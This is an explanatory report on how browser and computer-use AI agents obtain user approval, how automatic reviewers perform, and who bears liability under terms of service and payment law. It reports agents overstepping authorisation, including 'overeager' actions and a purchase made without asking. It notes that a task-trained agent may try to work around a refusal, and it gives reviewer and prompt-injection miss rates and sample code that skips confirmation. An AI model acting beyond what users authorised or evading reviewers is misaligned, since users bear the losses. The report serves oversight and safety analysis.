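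Claude in Chrome combines the two decisions. On some websites it asks before every action, and the user can choose "Always allow actions on this site". Claude can then click and type there without asking, but it still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions across the website. Someone used to ChatGPT could choose this option intending only to let Claude visit a site, and Claude might then also answer their messages there.

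#### Codex's lists

Codex has separate permissions for websites and apps. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* (22 June 2026) says that Codex asks the user about each new website, identified by its host, such as example.com. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it or decline. Always-allowed sites go on an allowlist, and a blocklist holds sites that Codex shouldn't use. If the user removes a site from either list, Codex can ask about it again. Another setting, which OpenAI marks "Elevated Risk", stops Codex from asking about any website.

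OpenAI lets users choose "Always allow" when Codex first asks to use a desktop app (June 2026). If the app is a web browser, this permission could be much broader than allowing one website, because Codex can work with any page where the user is already signed in.

In June, OpenAI offered no always-allow option for browser history. Codex had to ask each time, and each approval covered only that request. History can reveal search terms, internal company addresses and activity on the user's other devices, and a malicious page might trick Codex into copying it elsewhere. History also covers nearly every site the user has visited, whereas permission for one website exposes the user's account there. In the Chrome Web Store listing for its *ChatGPT* extension, OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT will always ask before it refers to browser history.

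OpenAI may have relaxed this since. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* (19 November 2026), a company's administrators can decide whether employees can save approvals that apply across all websites, including approvals for history. OpenAI doesn't say there whether individual subscribers have the same option.

### The case for automatic review

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that frequent prompts can make users less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex users at OpenAI responded to frequent prompts. Some turned off all restrictions, and others wrote rules so broad that they allowed almost any program to run. Users also approved commands they didn't understand.

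Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. In manual mode, it asks the user before it acts outside the sandbox. With OpenAI's automatic review, a separate agent decides instead. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three requests reached the user. Manual mode would have sent the user all 720, so automatic review reduced interruptions by a factor of 240, in line with the "roughly 200x" that Trębacz and colleagues report overall.

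They also explain that the reviewer should be a separate agent because OpenAI trains the main agent to finish tasks, so it may try to work around a refusal. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether the action should run.

Anthropic claims that automatic review also catches more than people do. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding manual approval to the automatic check would therefore make little difference for people who approve as readily as these testers. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, though, and someone checking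 an email to their own landlord might read more closely.

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatic ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

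### How often the reviewers fail

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Claude Code allows some low-risk actions, such as reading files, without a check and sends the rest to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is quick and blocks anything doubtful. In a set of real cases, it missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second stage reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17 per cent, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

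The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. All 52 were "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised.

| Product and date | What the test contained | Got through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
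| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not given |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | About 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% | About 0.9% |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Prompt injections that reached the model | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model | Not given |

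The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. They suggest that the reviewers stop attacks more reliably than they stop an agent that goes too far on its own. The low rate for Codex depends on the kind of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections that aimed to delete or alter data, 9.8 per cent got through, although they considered most of those cases too minor to block.

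Trajectory Labs compared the two companies directly in a test commissioned by Anthropic. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic review, while 42 (5.83 per cent) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. Claude's automatic review may explain little of the difference, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time against recent Claude models without it.

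Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a stress test of 128 ambiguous server administration scenarios. Claude Code's automatic mode let through 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped, many of them file edits that never reached the classifier. Such ambiguous cases are probably rare in ordinary work, so the figure is better evidence of where the design is weak than of how often it fails.

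#### From code to web pages

Most of these tests involved coding, where the reviewer can read in the command what it will do. A click on a web page is harder to judge. The reviewer in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the web pages and files that the agent has read, mainly so that an injected instruction can't also reach the reviewer. Anthropic says the reviewer in Chrome can see the latest screenshot. It probably needs to, since it can't interpret a click's position without seeing the page. But the screenshot may also contain the attacker's text, so the browser version could lose part of Claude Code's protection.

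Anthropic's results for Chrome cover only prompt injection, so they don't show how often the classifier catches the agent's own mistakes, such as sending a rent enquiry to the wrong Anna in the user's contacts. That action seems to match the request because the user did ask for an email to Anna. Claude Code's reviewer has a similar weakness. If the agent picks the wrong item from a list, the reviewer can't see where the choice came from.

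### Who answers for the reviewer's decision

One objection to automatic review is that users still answer for decisions they didn't make. As of 21 November 2026, Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they remain responsible for everything it does on their behalf, including the messages it sends. Under automatic review, a user may not learn about a message until someone replies to it, whereas manual approval would have given them a chance to refuse it.

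The reviewer's mistakes about consent add to the problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in Claude Code, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. If a user asks Claude to "sort out" a double booking, the reviewer might treat this as permission to cancel one of the two hotels, and the user would then be responsible for the cancellation.

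Vendors can answer that users who approve actions by habit are just as responsible as users who rely on automatic review, but less protected. Anthropic's own figures support this, though it concedes that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The Cowork panel's default settings are the same for both groups, and some users may never have noticed that they could choose a mode.

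Users can't always overrule the automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* (12 May 2026), a Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can deny the action again if company policy doesn't allow exceptions. The reviewer also halts Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, and the user then has to decide how to proceed. The reviewer can decide on access to new websites, but requests to use a desktop app still go to the user.

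### When to return to manual approval

Anthropic advises users to monitor Claude and review its work, or to consider approving actions manually, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. It also recommends starting on trusted sites and reading proposed actions especially carefully on new ones. For Claude Code, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

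Like OpenAI's advice for Codex, this requires users to predict where a task will lead. The Cowork panel also keeps the last mode the user chose, so someone who selects "Skip all approvals" for one harmless task will start the next session in the same mode, perhaps with a mailbox open, unless they remember to change it back.

| Mode or setting | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve", classic panel (12 November 2026) | Compare the plan with the request; answer prompts for sensitive steps and changes to the plan; check the result |
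| Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve", Cowork panel (12 November 2026) | Read each request; remember which sites no longer trigger one; check the result |
| Claude in Chrome, "Automatically approve" (12 November 2026) | Decide when the task needs manual approval; notice actions the reviewer misses; check the result |
| Claude in Chrome, "Skip all approvals" (12 November 2026) | Judge in advance whether everything in the task is safe; notice any trouble; change the mode back afterwards |
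| ChatGPT cloud browser, "Always ask" (28 November 2026) | Judge each new website; confirm consequential actions; check the result |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, "Auto approve" (28 November 2026) | Judge doubtful addresses; confirm consequential actions; notice when a trusted site is the wrong one for the task |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, "Always allow" (28 November 2026) | Block unsuitable sites in advance; confirm consequential actions; notice when ChatGPT opens a bad site |

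Anthropic says users should stop the task immediately if they see signs of trouble, such as Claude discussing unrelated topics, opening unexpected websites or asking for sensitive information. This again requires users to be watching.

Users also need to remove old standing permissions occasionally, because a site allowed for one task stays allowed after they have forgotten about it. In Claude in Chrome, users can revoke a site's permission in the extension's settings and view a history of permissions. As of 29 August 2026, OpenAI directs users to the "Computer use" settings for desktop apps and for websites in Chrome, and to the "Browser" settings for websites in the desktop app's built-in browser. The cloud browser has its own website settings. To keep ChatGPT out of an online shop, a user may therefore have to check three lists of websites, and also whether a browser is among the always-allowed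 apps.

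## Duties passed to developers and administrators

ChatGPT and Claude in Chrome come with their prompts and settings already built. When a vendor sells computer use as a programming interface, it supplies the model and a message format, and the developer has to build the approval prompt, the stop button and the takeover screen. If a supermarket builds a shopping assistant this way, its customers never see the vendor's own prompts, so whether they can refuse a wrong order depends on what the supermarket's programmers build.

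In a workplace, administrators also decide who may use the agent and where it may go. A supervisor, rather than the employee who requested the task, may then approve the agent's actions.

### What four interfaces return

Google's interface for Gemini has the most explicit approval signal. As of 7 September 2026, Google can attach a safety decision to an action that the model proposes, marking it as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. If it needs confirmation, the developer's program should ask the end user and return an acknowledgement if they agree. Google has seven categories of safety policy, including payments, messages, new accounts and legal terms. Developers can switch some off, but Google warns that the model may still request confirmation, so every program has to handle the signal.

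OpenAI's computer tool returns a list of clicks and keystrokes, sometimes with "pending safety checks" that the developer's program has to acknowledge. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a check that warned of malicious instructions. Such a warning concerns a suspected attack, so developers can't assume that an ordinary purchase will trigger one. OpenAI tells them to apply their own confirmation rules (23 November 2026) and states that "the model's request to act is not user permission".

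OpenAI recommends a different method for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model writes a short script to operate the browser (27 November 2026). One script can both fill in a form and submit it, so approving the script would cover both steps. A developer who wants an approval prompt before the submission has to build it into the functions that the script uses.

Anthropic's computer use tool has no separate approval signal. As of 25 September 2026, Anthropic returns a click in the same form whether it opens a menu or places an order, so the developer's program has to tell the two apart. In September 2025, Anthropic's classifiers still steered the model to ask the user for confirmation when they detected a likely prompt injection. The model now checks where the instruction came from, which may resolve some cases without asking the user.

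Nova Act is an AWS service for automating work in a browser. AWS's *Nova Act SDK* describes two functions that the developer has to write, one for approvals and one for takeovers. According to AWS, Nova Act calls one of them with a message to bring in a person when it can't resolve a situation or when someone has asked it to. But AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) also suggests using Nova Act to complete purchases autonomously, including the payment, so developers who want an approval before each payment should ask for one explicitly.

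| Interface and date | Approval signal | What the developer has to do | Position on automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini computer use, 7 September 2026 | A safety decision | Ask the end user and return an acknowledgement | Tells developers to ask the end user |
| OpenAI computer tool, November 2026 | Sometimes a pending safety check | Acknowledge checks and apply separate confirmation rules | No explicit ban; wants the user to confirm payments when they happen |
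| Anthropic computer use tool, 25 September 2026 | No separate signal | Recognise consequential actions and check before each one | No explicit ban; wants end users to consent before computer use starts |
| Amazon Nova Act, 26 August 2026 | A call to the developer's approval or takeover function | Write both functions and find a person to respond | Developer decides where to involve a person |

These are positions in technical documentation. The contracts that developers accept are separate and could be stricter.

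A ban on all automatic approval would also rule out some sensible designs. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent fills in a visitor badge form. The function that confirms its actions allows only the name "Mira" and a click on "Create badge", without asking anyone. That rule may well be safer than a person who approves by habit. But the vendor couldn't tell this function from one that approves every action.

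### One click on "Place order"

Suppose the supermarket uses Google's interface, and a customer's cart is ready for checkout. The exchange could go as follows:

1. The supermarket's program sends the model the customer's request and a screenshot of the checkout page.
2. The model proposes a click at position (500, 870), on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, and gives its intent as placing the order. Google's safety system adds the decision "require_confirmation" and an explanation.
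3. The program holds the click and shows the customer a prompt.
4. If the customer agrees, the program converts the position to pixels. On a screen of 1,440 by 900, that is (720, 783). It then clicks.
5. The program returns a new screenshot, with a field called "safety_acknowledgement" set to true.

The developer decides what the customer reads in step 3. The explanation in Google's example, "Must check check-box", would not tell a shopper the price or the contents of the cart. The supermarket can show both by taking them from its own ordering system, which would also avoid a wrong total like the one in the egg purchase.

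The page may change while the customer is deciding. In OpenAI's example of a parcel pickup page, the program rechecks the click position just before clicking, in case the button has moved. A shopping assistant should also recheck the total. Otherwise, a customer who approved a $40 order might pay $46 because a discount expired before the order was placed.

If the user declines an action, the program must not carry it out, and the developer has to decide what to tell the model. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* (June 2026) suggests sending the model different feedback or ending the interaction. OpenAI wants the program to report which actions ran and which did not, and one of its examples returns "The user declined this execution."

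A program using Anthropic's tool has to report on every action in a series, or the interface rejects its next request. Anthropic explains how to report a failed action and the later actions the program skipped, but not how to report a user's refusal. A developer could use the same format for a refusal, but the report should state that the user refused. If a user refuses an order and the model receives only a failure report, it might try to place the order another way.

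### What the user loses without a prompt

A developer can send the acknowledgement without showing the customer the prompt. In the exchange above, Google receives the acknowledgement only in step 5, after the click. OpenAI's interface has the same weakness, because the developer's program returns the acknowledgement with the next screenshot. Neither company can tell from this field whether the customer pressed a button or the program filled in the answer.

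Some sample code makes it easy to leave out the user's confirmation. Google's example confirmation function displays the explanation, then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. A comment gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, so Google presumably expects developers to add the question themselves. If a developer copied the function unchanged, the software would approve every flagged action without asking the user.

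*Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which provides browsers for agents, describes a starter program that acknowledges OpenAI's safety checks automatically by default. Steel considers this suitable for a first experiment but tells developers to show the checks to a person in production. Developers have a practical reason to automate the acknowledgment, because OpenAI's API rejects a request if the program hasn't acknowledged a check. One forum poster who received this error asked how to make the agent ignore the check and continue.

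If a prompt is missing, the supermarket customer's order goes through at whatever total the page shows, and the customer may first learn of a mistake from an email receipt. If the customer complains, the supermarket's log could make matters worse by showing an acknowledgement for an order the customer never saw. A developer can avoid this by recording the text of each prompt and the customer's answer separately from the field sent to the vendor.

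A program can also fail to pass on a question in the model's ordinary text output. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the model output a message that it was confirming an action with the user, but the interface returned no safety check to acknowledge. The task stalled, and repeating the request ended it as though it were complete. The post concerns a preview model, which OpenAI shut down in July 2026, according to Orgo, a provider of cloud computers for agents. OpenAI still advises developers to check the model's text for requests for help.

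### Which actions should reach the user

OpenAI gives developers a much more detailed list of actions that require the user's involvement than it gives ChatGPT users. As of 23 November 2026, the developers' list has three levels.

| Level | What the user does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | Takes over and performs the step | The final step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning |
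| Confirmation at the time | Approves immediately before the action | Payments; messages; deletions; new software; changes to sharing settings; CAPTCHAs |
| Approval in advance | Can give permission in the original request | Signing in to a site the user named; uploading or renaming files; passing age verification |

Under these rules, a customer who writes "buy the usual groceries and pay for them" should still get a prompt before the payment. If the customer asks the agent to sign in to a particular shop, the agent can do so without a further prompt.

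Developers should also wait until just before a risky step to ask the user for confirmation, so that the agent can finish the safe work first. Personal data requires an earlier prompt because OpenAI counts typing it into a form as sending it. The program should therefore ask before the agent types a phone number, for example, unless the user has already approved that use. The prompt should name the data, the recipient and the purpose. Several risky steps can share one prompt if they are clearly defined and about to happen.

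The vendors disagree about CAPTCHAs. OpenAI lets the agent solve one after the user confirms. AWS recommends that a person take over and solve it. Google offers developers instructions for the model that forbid it from solving CAPTCHAs but also tell it to ask the user to confirm before solving one. The model could treat this as a complete ban or as permission with the user's consent, so the developer would need to rewrite the instructions to make the user's role clear.

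Instructions of this kind also depend on the model following them. OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions in their own programs too. For instance, the supermarket's ordering system could reject any order from the agent without a record of the customer's approval, even if the model has mistaken the order button for something harmless.

### Building the stop button and takeover screen

A user who notices a mistake can stop the agent only if the developer has provided a way to do it. OpenAI tells developers to support cancellation and to limit a task's steps, time or cost. One of its sample programs stops after 20 replies from the model. This limit can end an endless loop, but users still need a stop button because an agent could place a wrong order in fewer than 20 replies.

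OpenAI also provides a demonstration in which the user watches an agent fill in a fictional reservation. The user can take control, return it or stop the agent, but the developer still has to adapt these controls to a real product. With Google's interface, developers can define a function that lets the model hand control to the user and give a reason. They also have to build the screen on which the user takes over.

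A takeover screen needs to stop the agent from acting while a person uses the browser. AWS warns people not to touch the browser while Nova Act is carrying out an instruction, because the model doesn't track what they change. If a customer corrected the delivery address while the agent was running, the agent might overwrite the correction or click where a button used to be. AWS's takeover function avoids this by giving a person control of the browser through a live video stream.

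### Administrators and supervisors at work

An administrator has usually made several decisions before an employee sees a prompt. At companies that use Nova Act, administrators control which features each employee can use through AWS's general access management system. OpenAI lets companies limit saved approvals, as well as exceptions to automatic refusals.

The company can also restrict which pages an agent visits. With Nova Act, a developer can write a function that checks the address of each page and stops the agent if the page isn't allowed. Nova Act also blocks file uploads and access to local files unless the developer permits particular folders. Ordinary program code enforces these limits, but the agent can still encounter prompt injections on allowed sites, and AWS names forum comments and social media posts as possible sources.

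#### Who answers the prompt

AWS offers approval software that companies can run in their own AWS accounts. When Nova Act needs a decision, the software alerts a supervisor by email or Slack. The supervisor sees a screenshot and chooses an answer, such as "Approve" or "Reject". A separate dashboard lists pending requests and past decisions. Companies can instead build their own system.

This arrangement moves the check from the employee to a supervisor. Suppose an employee asks the agent to order 12 office chairs, and it puts 20 in the cart. The supervisor can see the order in the screenshot and judge whether the company can afford it, but may not know that the employee wanted 12. The employee would catch the mistake but doesn't get the approval request. A company could reduce this risk by showing the supervisor the employee's original request beside the screenshot or by having the employee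 approve the order first.

AWS says its software automatically routes requests to supervisors, but its user guide doesn't explain how the software chooses among them or whether employees may approve their own requests. The guide also leaves the company using the software to decide what happens when nobody answers. It recommends setting time limits by task, such as allowing more time for a sign-in than for a CAPTCHA, and planning for requests that expire. If a payment request expires, the safest choice is to cancel the payment, but the employee then needs to be told that the purchase didn't go through.

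#### What the company can see

Administrators can review each run of Nova Act step by step in AWS's console. AWS stores the instructions, screenshots and responses temporarily, and a company can keep copies in its own storage indefinitely. Anthropic leaves nearly all of this record-keeping to developers. Screenshots and actions from its tool stay in the developer's environment, apart from what Anthropic processes to answer each request. The developer has to keep a log.

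These records help a company find out why an agent ordered 20 chairs, but they can also contain private information. AWS advises developers to enter passwords directly into the browser instead of including them in the agent's instructions. A screenshot can still capture anything visible on the page. An employee who takes over to sign in to a payroll site may not know whether the company will keep an image of the next page.

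Even if a supervisor handles the approvals, the employee still has to write a clear request and compare the result with it, because the employee may be the only person who knows exactly what they wanted. AWS also tells its customers to monitor Nova Act and review its actions, especially on pages with text from the public, but doesn't say whether the developer, the supervisor or the employee should do this. If a company doesn't assign the job, the supervisor could look only at approval requests while the employee assumes that the supervisor is watching the rest.

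## What the terms of service make the user answer for

A user who is liable for an agent's mistake has to bear the loss even if they didn't neglect an intervention duty, such as reading a prompt or checking an order. If an agent orders 20 chairs instead of 12 and never asks for approval, the user hasn't ignored anything, but someone still has to pay for the eight extra chairs or send them back.

Google tells users of auto browse (26 August 2026) that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Users can't refuse a purchase that Gemini makes without asking, so Google holds them responsible for more than they can prevent by answering prompts. Users who watch constantly could stop some of these purchases, but they may not react before the agent clicks.

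### Clauses on agents' actions

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give Dots and "related agentic features". They are responsible for the actions these agents take and the content they share. A separate paragraph requires users to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including by setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing what the agent does. Responsibility doesn't depend on a failure of oversight, so a user who sets a sensible limit and reads every prompt is still responsible for the agent's mistakes.

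OpenAI doesn't explain how much oversight is appropriate. Checking the result might be enough when the agent compares flights, but a payment probably calls for more. ChatGPT's cloud browser can also keep working after the user turns off the phone (28 November 2026), and it isn't clear whether someone who uses this feature as advertised is supervising enough. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the clauses on Dots to 30 September 2026, the day after OpenAI launched Dots.

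Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. Users also agree not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. They can check a summary before using it, but unless Claude asks first, they can check a sent email or a submitted form only after it has taken effect.

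Google's general terms date from May 2024, before any of these agents existed. The company's explicit statement about agents' actions is on a help page, which a court might give less weight than a contract the user accepted. Loyal Agents, a research project on the duties of AI agents, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. It found that all four companies shifted risk to the user and that a paid subscription didn't materially change this.

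The table also draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| Company and date of terms | Responsible for the agent's actions | Supervision or review | Warranty | Limit on the company's liability | Who must indemnify the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026; agent clauses as of 13 November 2026 | User | Oversight appropriate to the task | None; "as is" | The greater of $100 or 12 months' payments for the service | Businesses and organisations |
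| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | User | Independent confirmation before relying on an action | None; "as is" | The greater of $100 or six months' payments | All users |
| Google, 22 May 2024; help page of 26 August 2026 | User, according to the help page | The help page advises monitoring | None; "as is" | The greater of $200 or 12 months' payments | Not covered in Loyal Agents' comparison |

According to ConductAtlas, Perplexity limits its liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, and excludes indirect losses. Perplexity has separate terms for its Comet browser.

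These limits are low compared with what an agent can cost its user. Suppose a subscriber has paid $20 a month for a year, and the agent mistakenly cancels a non-refundable holiday worth $3,000. The subscriber could recover at most $120 from Anthropic (6 × $20) or $240 from OpenAI or Google (12 × $20). A free user could recover at most $100 from Anthropic or OpenAI and $200 from Google. Users would first have to show that the company was liable, and the warranty disclaimers make that harder.

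OpenAI excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, but not direct losses, which would presumably include the price of the holiday. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, so its $120 limit would matter only where the law doesn't allow that exclusion.

The companies differ most on indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. OpenAI requires one only from businesses and organisations. Anthropic requires one from every user, and its indemnity covers legal fees from claims related to Claude's actions. If Claude sent a stranger an accusation meant for the user's landlord, and the stranger sued Anthropic, the company could in principle ask the user to pay for its lawyers.

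Both companies apply these limits only as far as local law permits. Some countries and US states don't allow companies to disclaim certain warranties or limit certain damages, so two users with the same loss may have different rights. The assignment of responsibility varies less by location, and the terms for Anthropic's Irish company contain the same clause on responsibility for actions.

OpenAI generally requires US users to resolve disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, and prohibits class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still take an individual claim to small claims court. Arbitration decisions don't bind later cases, so disputes resolved this way would do little to settle the law on AI agents.

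### Authorised and unauthorised charges

People are more likely to dispute a $31 grocery charge with their bank than to sue an AI company over it, and the outcome of the dispute may depend on whether the charge was authorised.

US federal credit card rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. They define unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A buyer has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct reasonably led others to believe the buyer was allowed to act. If a user signs an agent in to a shop where a card is on file, the agent's order looks to the shop like a normal customer's. The bank could then argue that the agent had apparent authority, even if the user had told it not to buy anything.

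Debit card rules raise a similar problem. They generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Congress and regulators wrote both sets with people in mind, and it is unclear how far those rules apply to software.

Bank of America, Capital One and ING are among the banks warning customers to be careful about the permissions they give AI shopping assistants, according to KSL, a news outlet in Utah. The banks say a customer who authorised an assistant to make purchases may have to pay even if it misunderstood the request. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, told Kiplinger that banks regard an authorised AI's actions as the customer's responsibility. Painter has a commercial interest in stronger checks, but his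 account agrees with the banks' warnings.

OpenAI requires users to monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. The bank may respond that the user authorised the agent. Since OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for the transaction, the user could be left without recourse to either company.

Federal rules also cover certain billing errors, so a customer could still dispute a duplicate charge or an order that never arrived, whether or not the agent had authority to make the purchase.

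American Express has gone further than the rules require. Kiplinger reports that it is currently the only credit card provider to protect customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Kiplinger doesn't describe the conditions, which might, for example, exclude a wrong item that the customer approved or purchases by agents that American Express doesn't recognise. ChatGPT Wallet accepts American Express cards, but some purchases made through it may not qualify.

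Kiplinger also passes on Painter's advice to give an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance and to turn on payment alerts. The limited balance protects the user without requiring attention. Alerts help only after a purchase, as when the columnist Geoffrey Fowler learned from his credit card app that Operator had bought eggs.

Stripe, whose Link wallet handles payments for Meta's Muse, also makes users responsible for "the purchases you make" in its *Consumer Terms of Service*, and makes sellers responsible for the goods. This wording doesn't settle whether a purchase Muse made without approval would count as one the user made. The protections Stripe advertises for Link, including free returns on eligible orders, may therefore be more useful than arguing over the contract.

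The National Payments Corporation of India, the country's payment operator, paused work in 2026 on a protocol that would let agents make small payments without the user approving each one. People familiar with the project told Business Standard that the operator was working on user protection and liability for agents' mistakes.

### Contracts made by software

Even if the bank treats a charge as authorised, the customer may be able to cancel the sale itself. The main US law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act covers "electronic agents", which it defines as automated means used to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. The definition covers ordinary automated ordering systems as well as AI.

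The Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy organisation, concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases for their users. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviews it. A user therefore can't cancel an order just by showing that software placed it.

The Act lets individuals cancel some transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this applies even if the user made the error, and companies can't override it with a contract term that makes the user liable for every mistake. Vendors therefore have a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to ask for confirmation before a purchase.

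This protection fits browser agents imperfectly. Section 10 of the Act deals with errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 20 instead of 2 into a shop's automated checkout. With a browser agent, the software acting for the customer may have made the error. A court would have to decide whether that counts as the customer's own error, and whether a checkout page shown only to the agent gave the customer an opportunity to correct it.

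The customer must also notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them, so someone who has eaten the eggs can't use this rule. The claim is against the seller, so cancelling the sale may return the purchase price but doesn't make the AI company pay for other losses.

### Three kinds of mistake

#### The user approved a wrong order

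Suppose a user asks for shoes in size 43, the agent puts size 42 in the cart, and the user approves the order without noticing. Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, the user bears the loss. Here the user's liability matches their duty to check the order, because the approval prompt gave them a chance to refuse it. A bank would probably treat the charge as authorised, and the Act's rule on errors is unlikely to help because the user could have corrected the size. The most promising remedy is to return the shoes under the shop's returns policy.

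The user has a better argument if the approval prompt was wrong. Operator had quoted Fowler a lower price than he paid for his eggs. If it had asked him to approve that lower total, he would have agreed to a purchase, but arguably not at the price he was charged. It is unsettled whether such an approval covers the actual price. The shop could reply that it displayed the correct total and shouldn't have to pay for another company's misreading.

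#### The agent bought without asking

Fowler had asked Operator only to look for eggs, not to buy them. OpenAI added its current agent clauses more than a year later, but they show how it would probably treat such a purchase now. They make users responsible for transactions "made on your behalf". A user in Fowler's position could argue that an order he hadn't requested wasn't made on his behalf. OpenAI could answer that the agent was acting for him throughout, with access he had given it. Google's notice mentions unexpected purchases, so it leaves users less room to argue that they aren't responsible for an order they didn't request.

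The user and the bank would argue over whether the agent had apparent authority to place the order. The user never agreed to it, but the shop saw a signed-in customer with a saved card. Keeping the goods would weaken the user's case, since card use counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder received no benefit from it.

The Act's rule on errors could also matter most in this case, because the user saw no prompt and had no practical way to correct the order. A shop could respond that its checkout page offered a review and the user's own software clicked past it. The answer isn't obvious, because the rule is written as if the person who makes the error also sees the page.

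#### A malicious page misled the agent

Google's statement about responsibility makes no exception for prompt injection. Claude's actions are at the user's "sole" risk, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for losses from third-party content. Under these terms, users answer for attacks they may have been unable to see.

How the bank treats the loss could depend on how the money left the account. If the page tricked the agent into revealing a card number that a thief then used, the charge would look like ordinary card fraud. If the agent paid a fake shop, the bank might treat the payment as if a fraudster had deceived the customer into making it. A fraudulent seller could hardly enforce the sale in court, but the user may never find out who the seller was.

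A user might also claim that the vendor was negligent, since vendors know about prompt injection and measure how often it works on their agents. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for negligence as far as the law permits. Even without that exclusion, the vendor could point to its safeguards and published warnings. The user would have to show that reasonable precautions would have stopped the attack, and nobody has established what precautions are reasonable for a browser agent.

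### What transaction records can prove

Many of these disputes depend on what the user asked for and what the agent did. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), researcher Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the payment service's shows the charge, and the AI company's shows the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

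The instruction limiting the agent's task stays with the AI company, so the shop may never learn of it. Luitel explains that many services give an application an access token, a piece of data that lets it use an account without the password. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier. When the agent presents the token at checkout, the shop sees that it is valid and accepts the order.

Luitel proposes converting the user's request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, these could be at most 15 minutes of searching, no purchase and no transfer of buying power to another agent. The user would approve the limits before the agent started, and the AI company would sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task. Each company would check an action against the limits before carrying it out. Later changes to the records would be detectable.

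Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides some of this. Business Standard reports that Google says the protocol can restrict how much an agent spends and under what conditions it buys. It can also link the user, the merchant and the payment processor in a verifiable record. According to Fortune, the records can show what information each participant received. In a dispute over the shirt, a record could show that the user never authorised a purchase, or that the shop received an order above the $30 limit.

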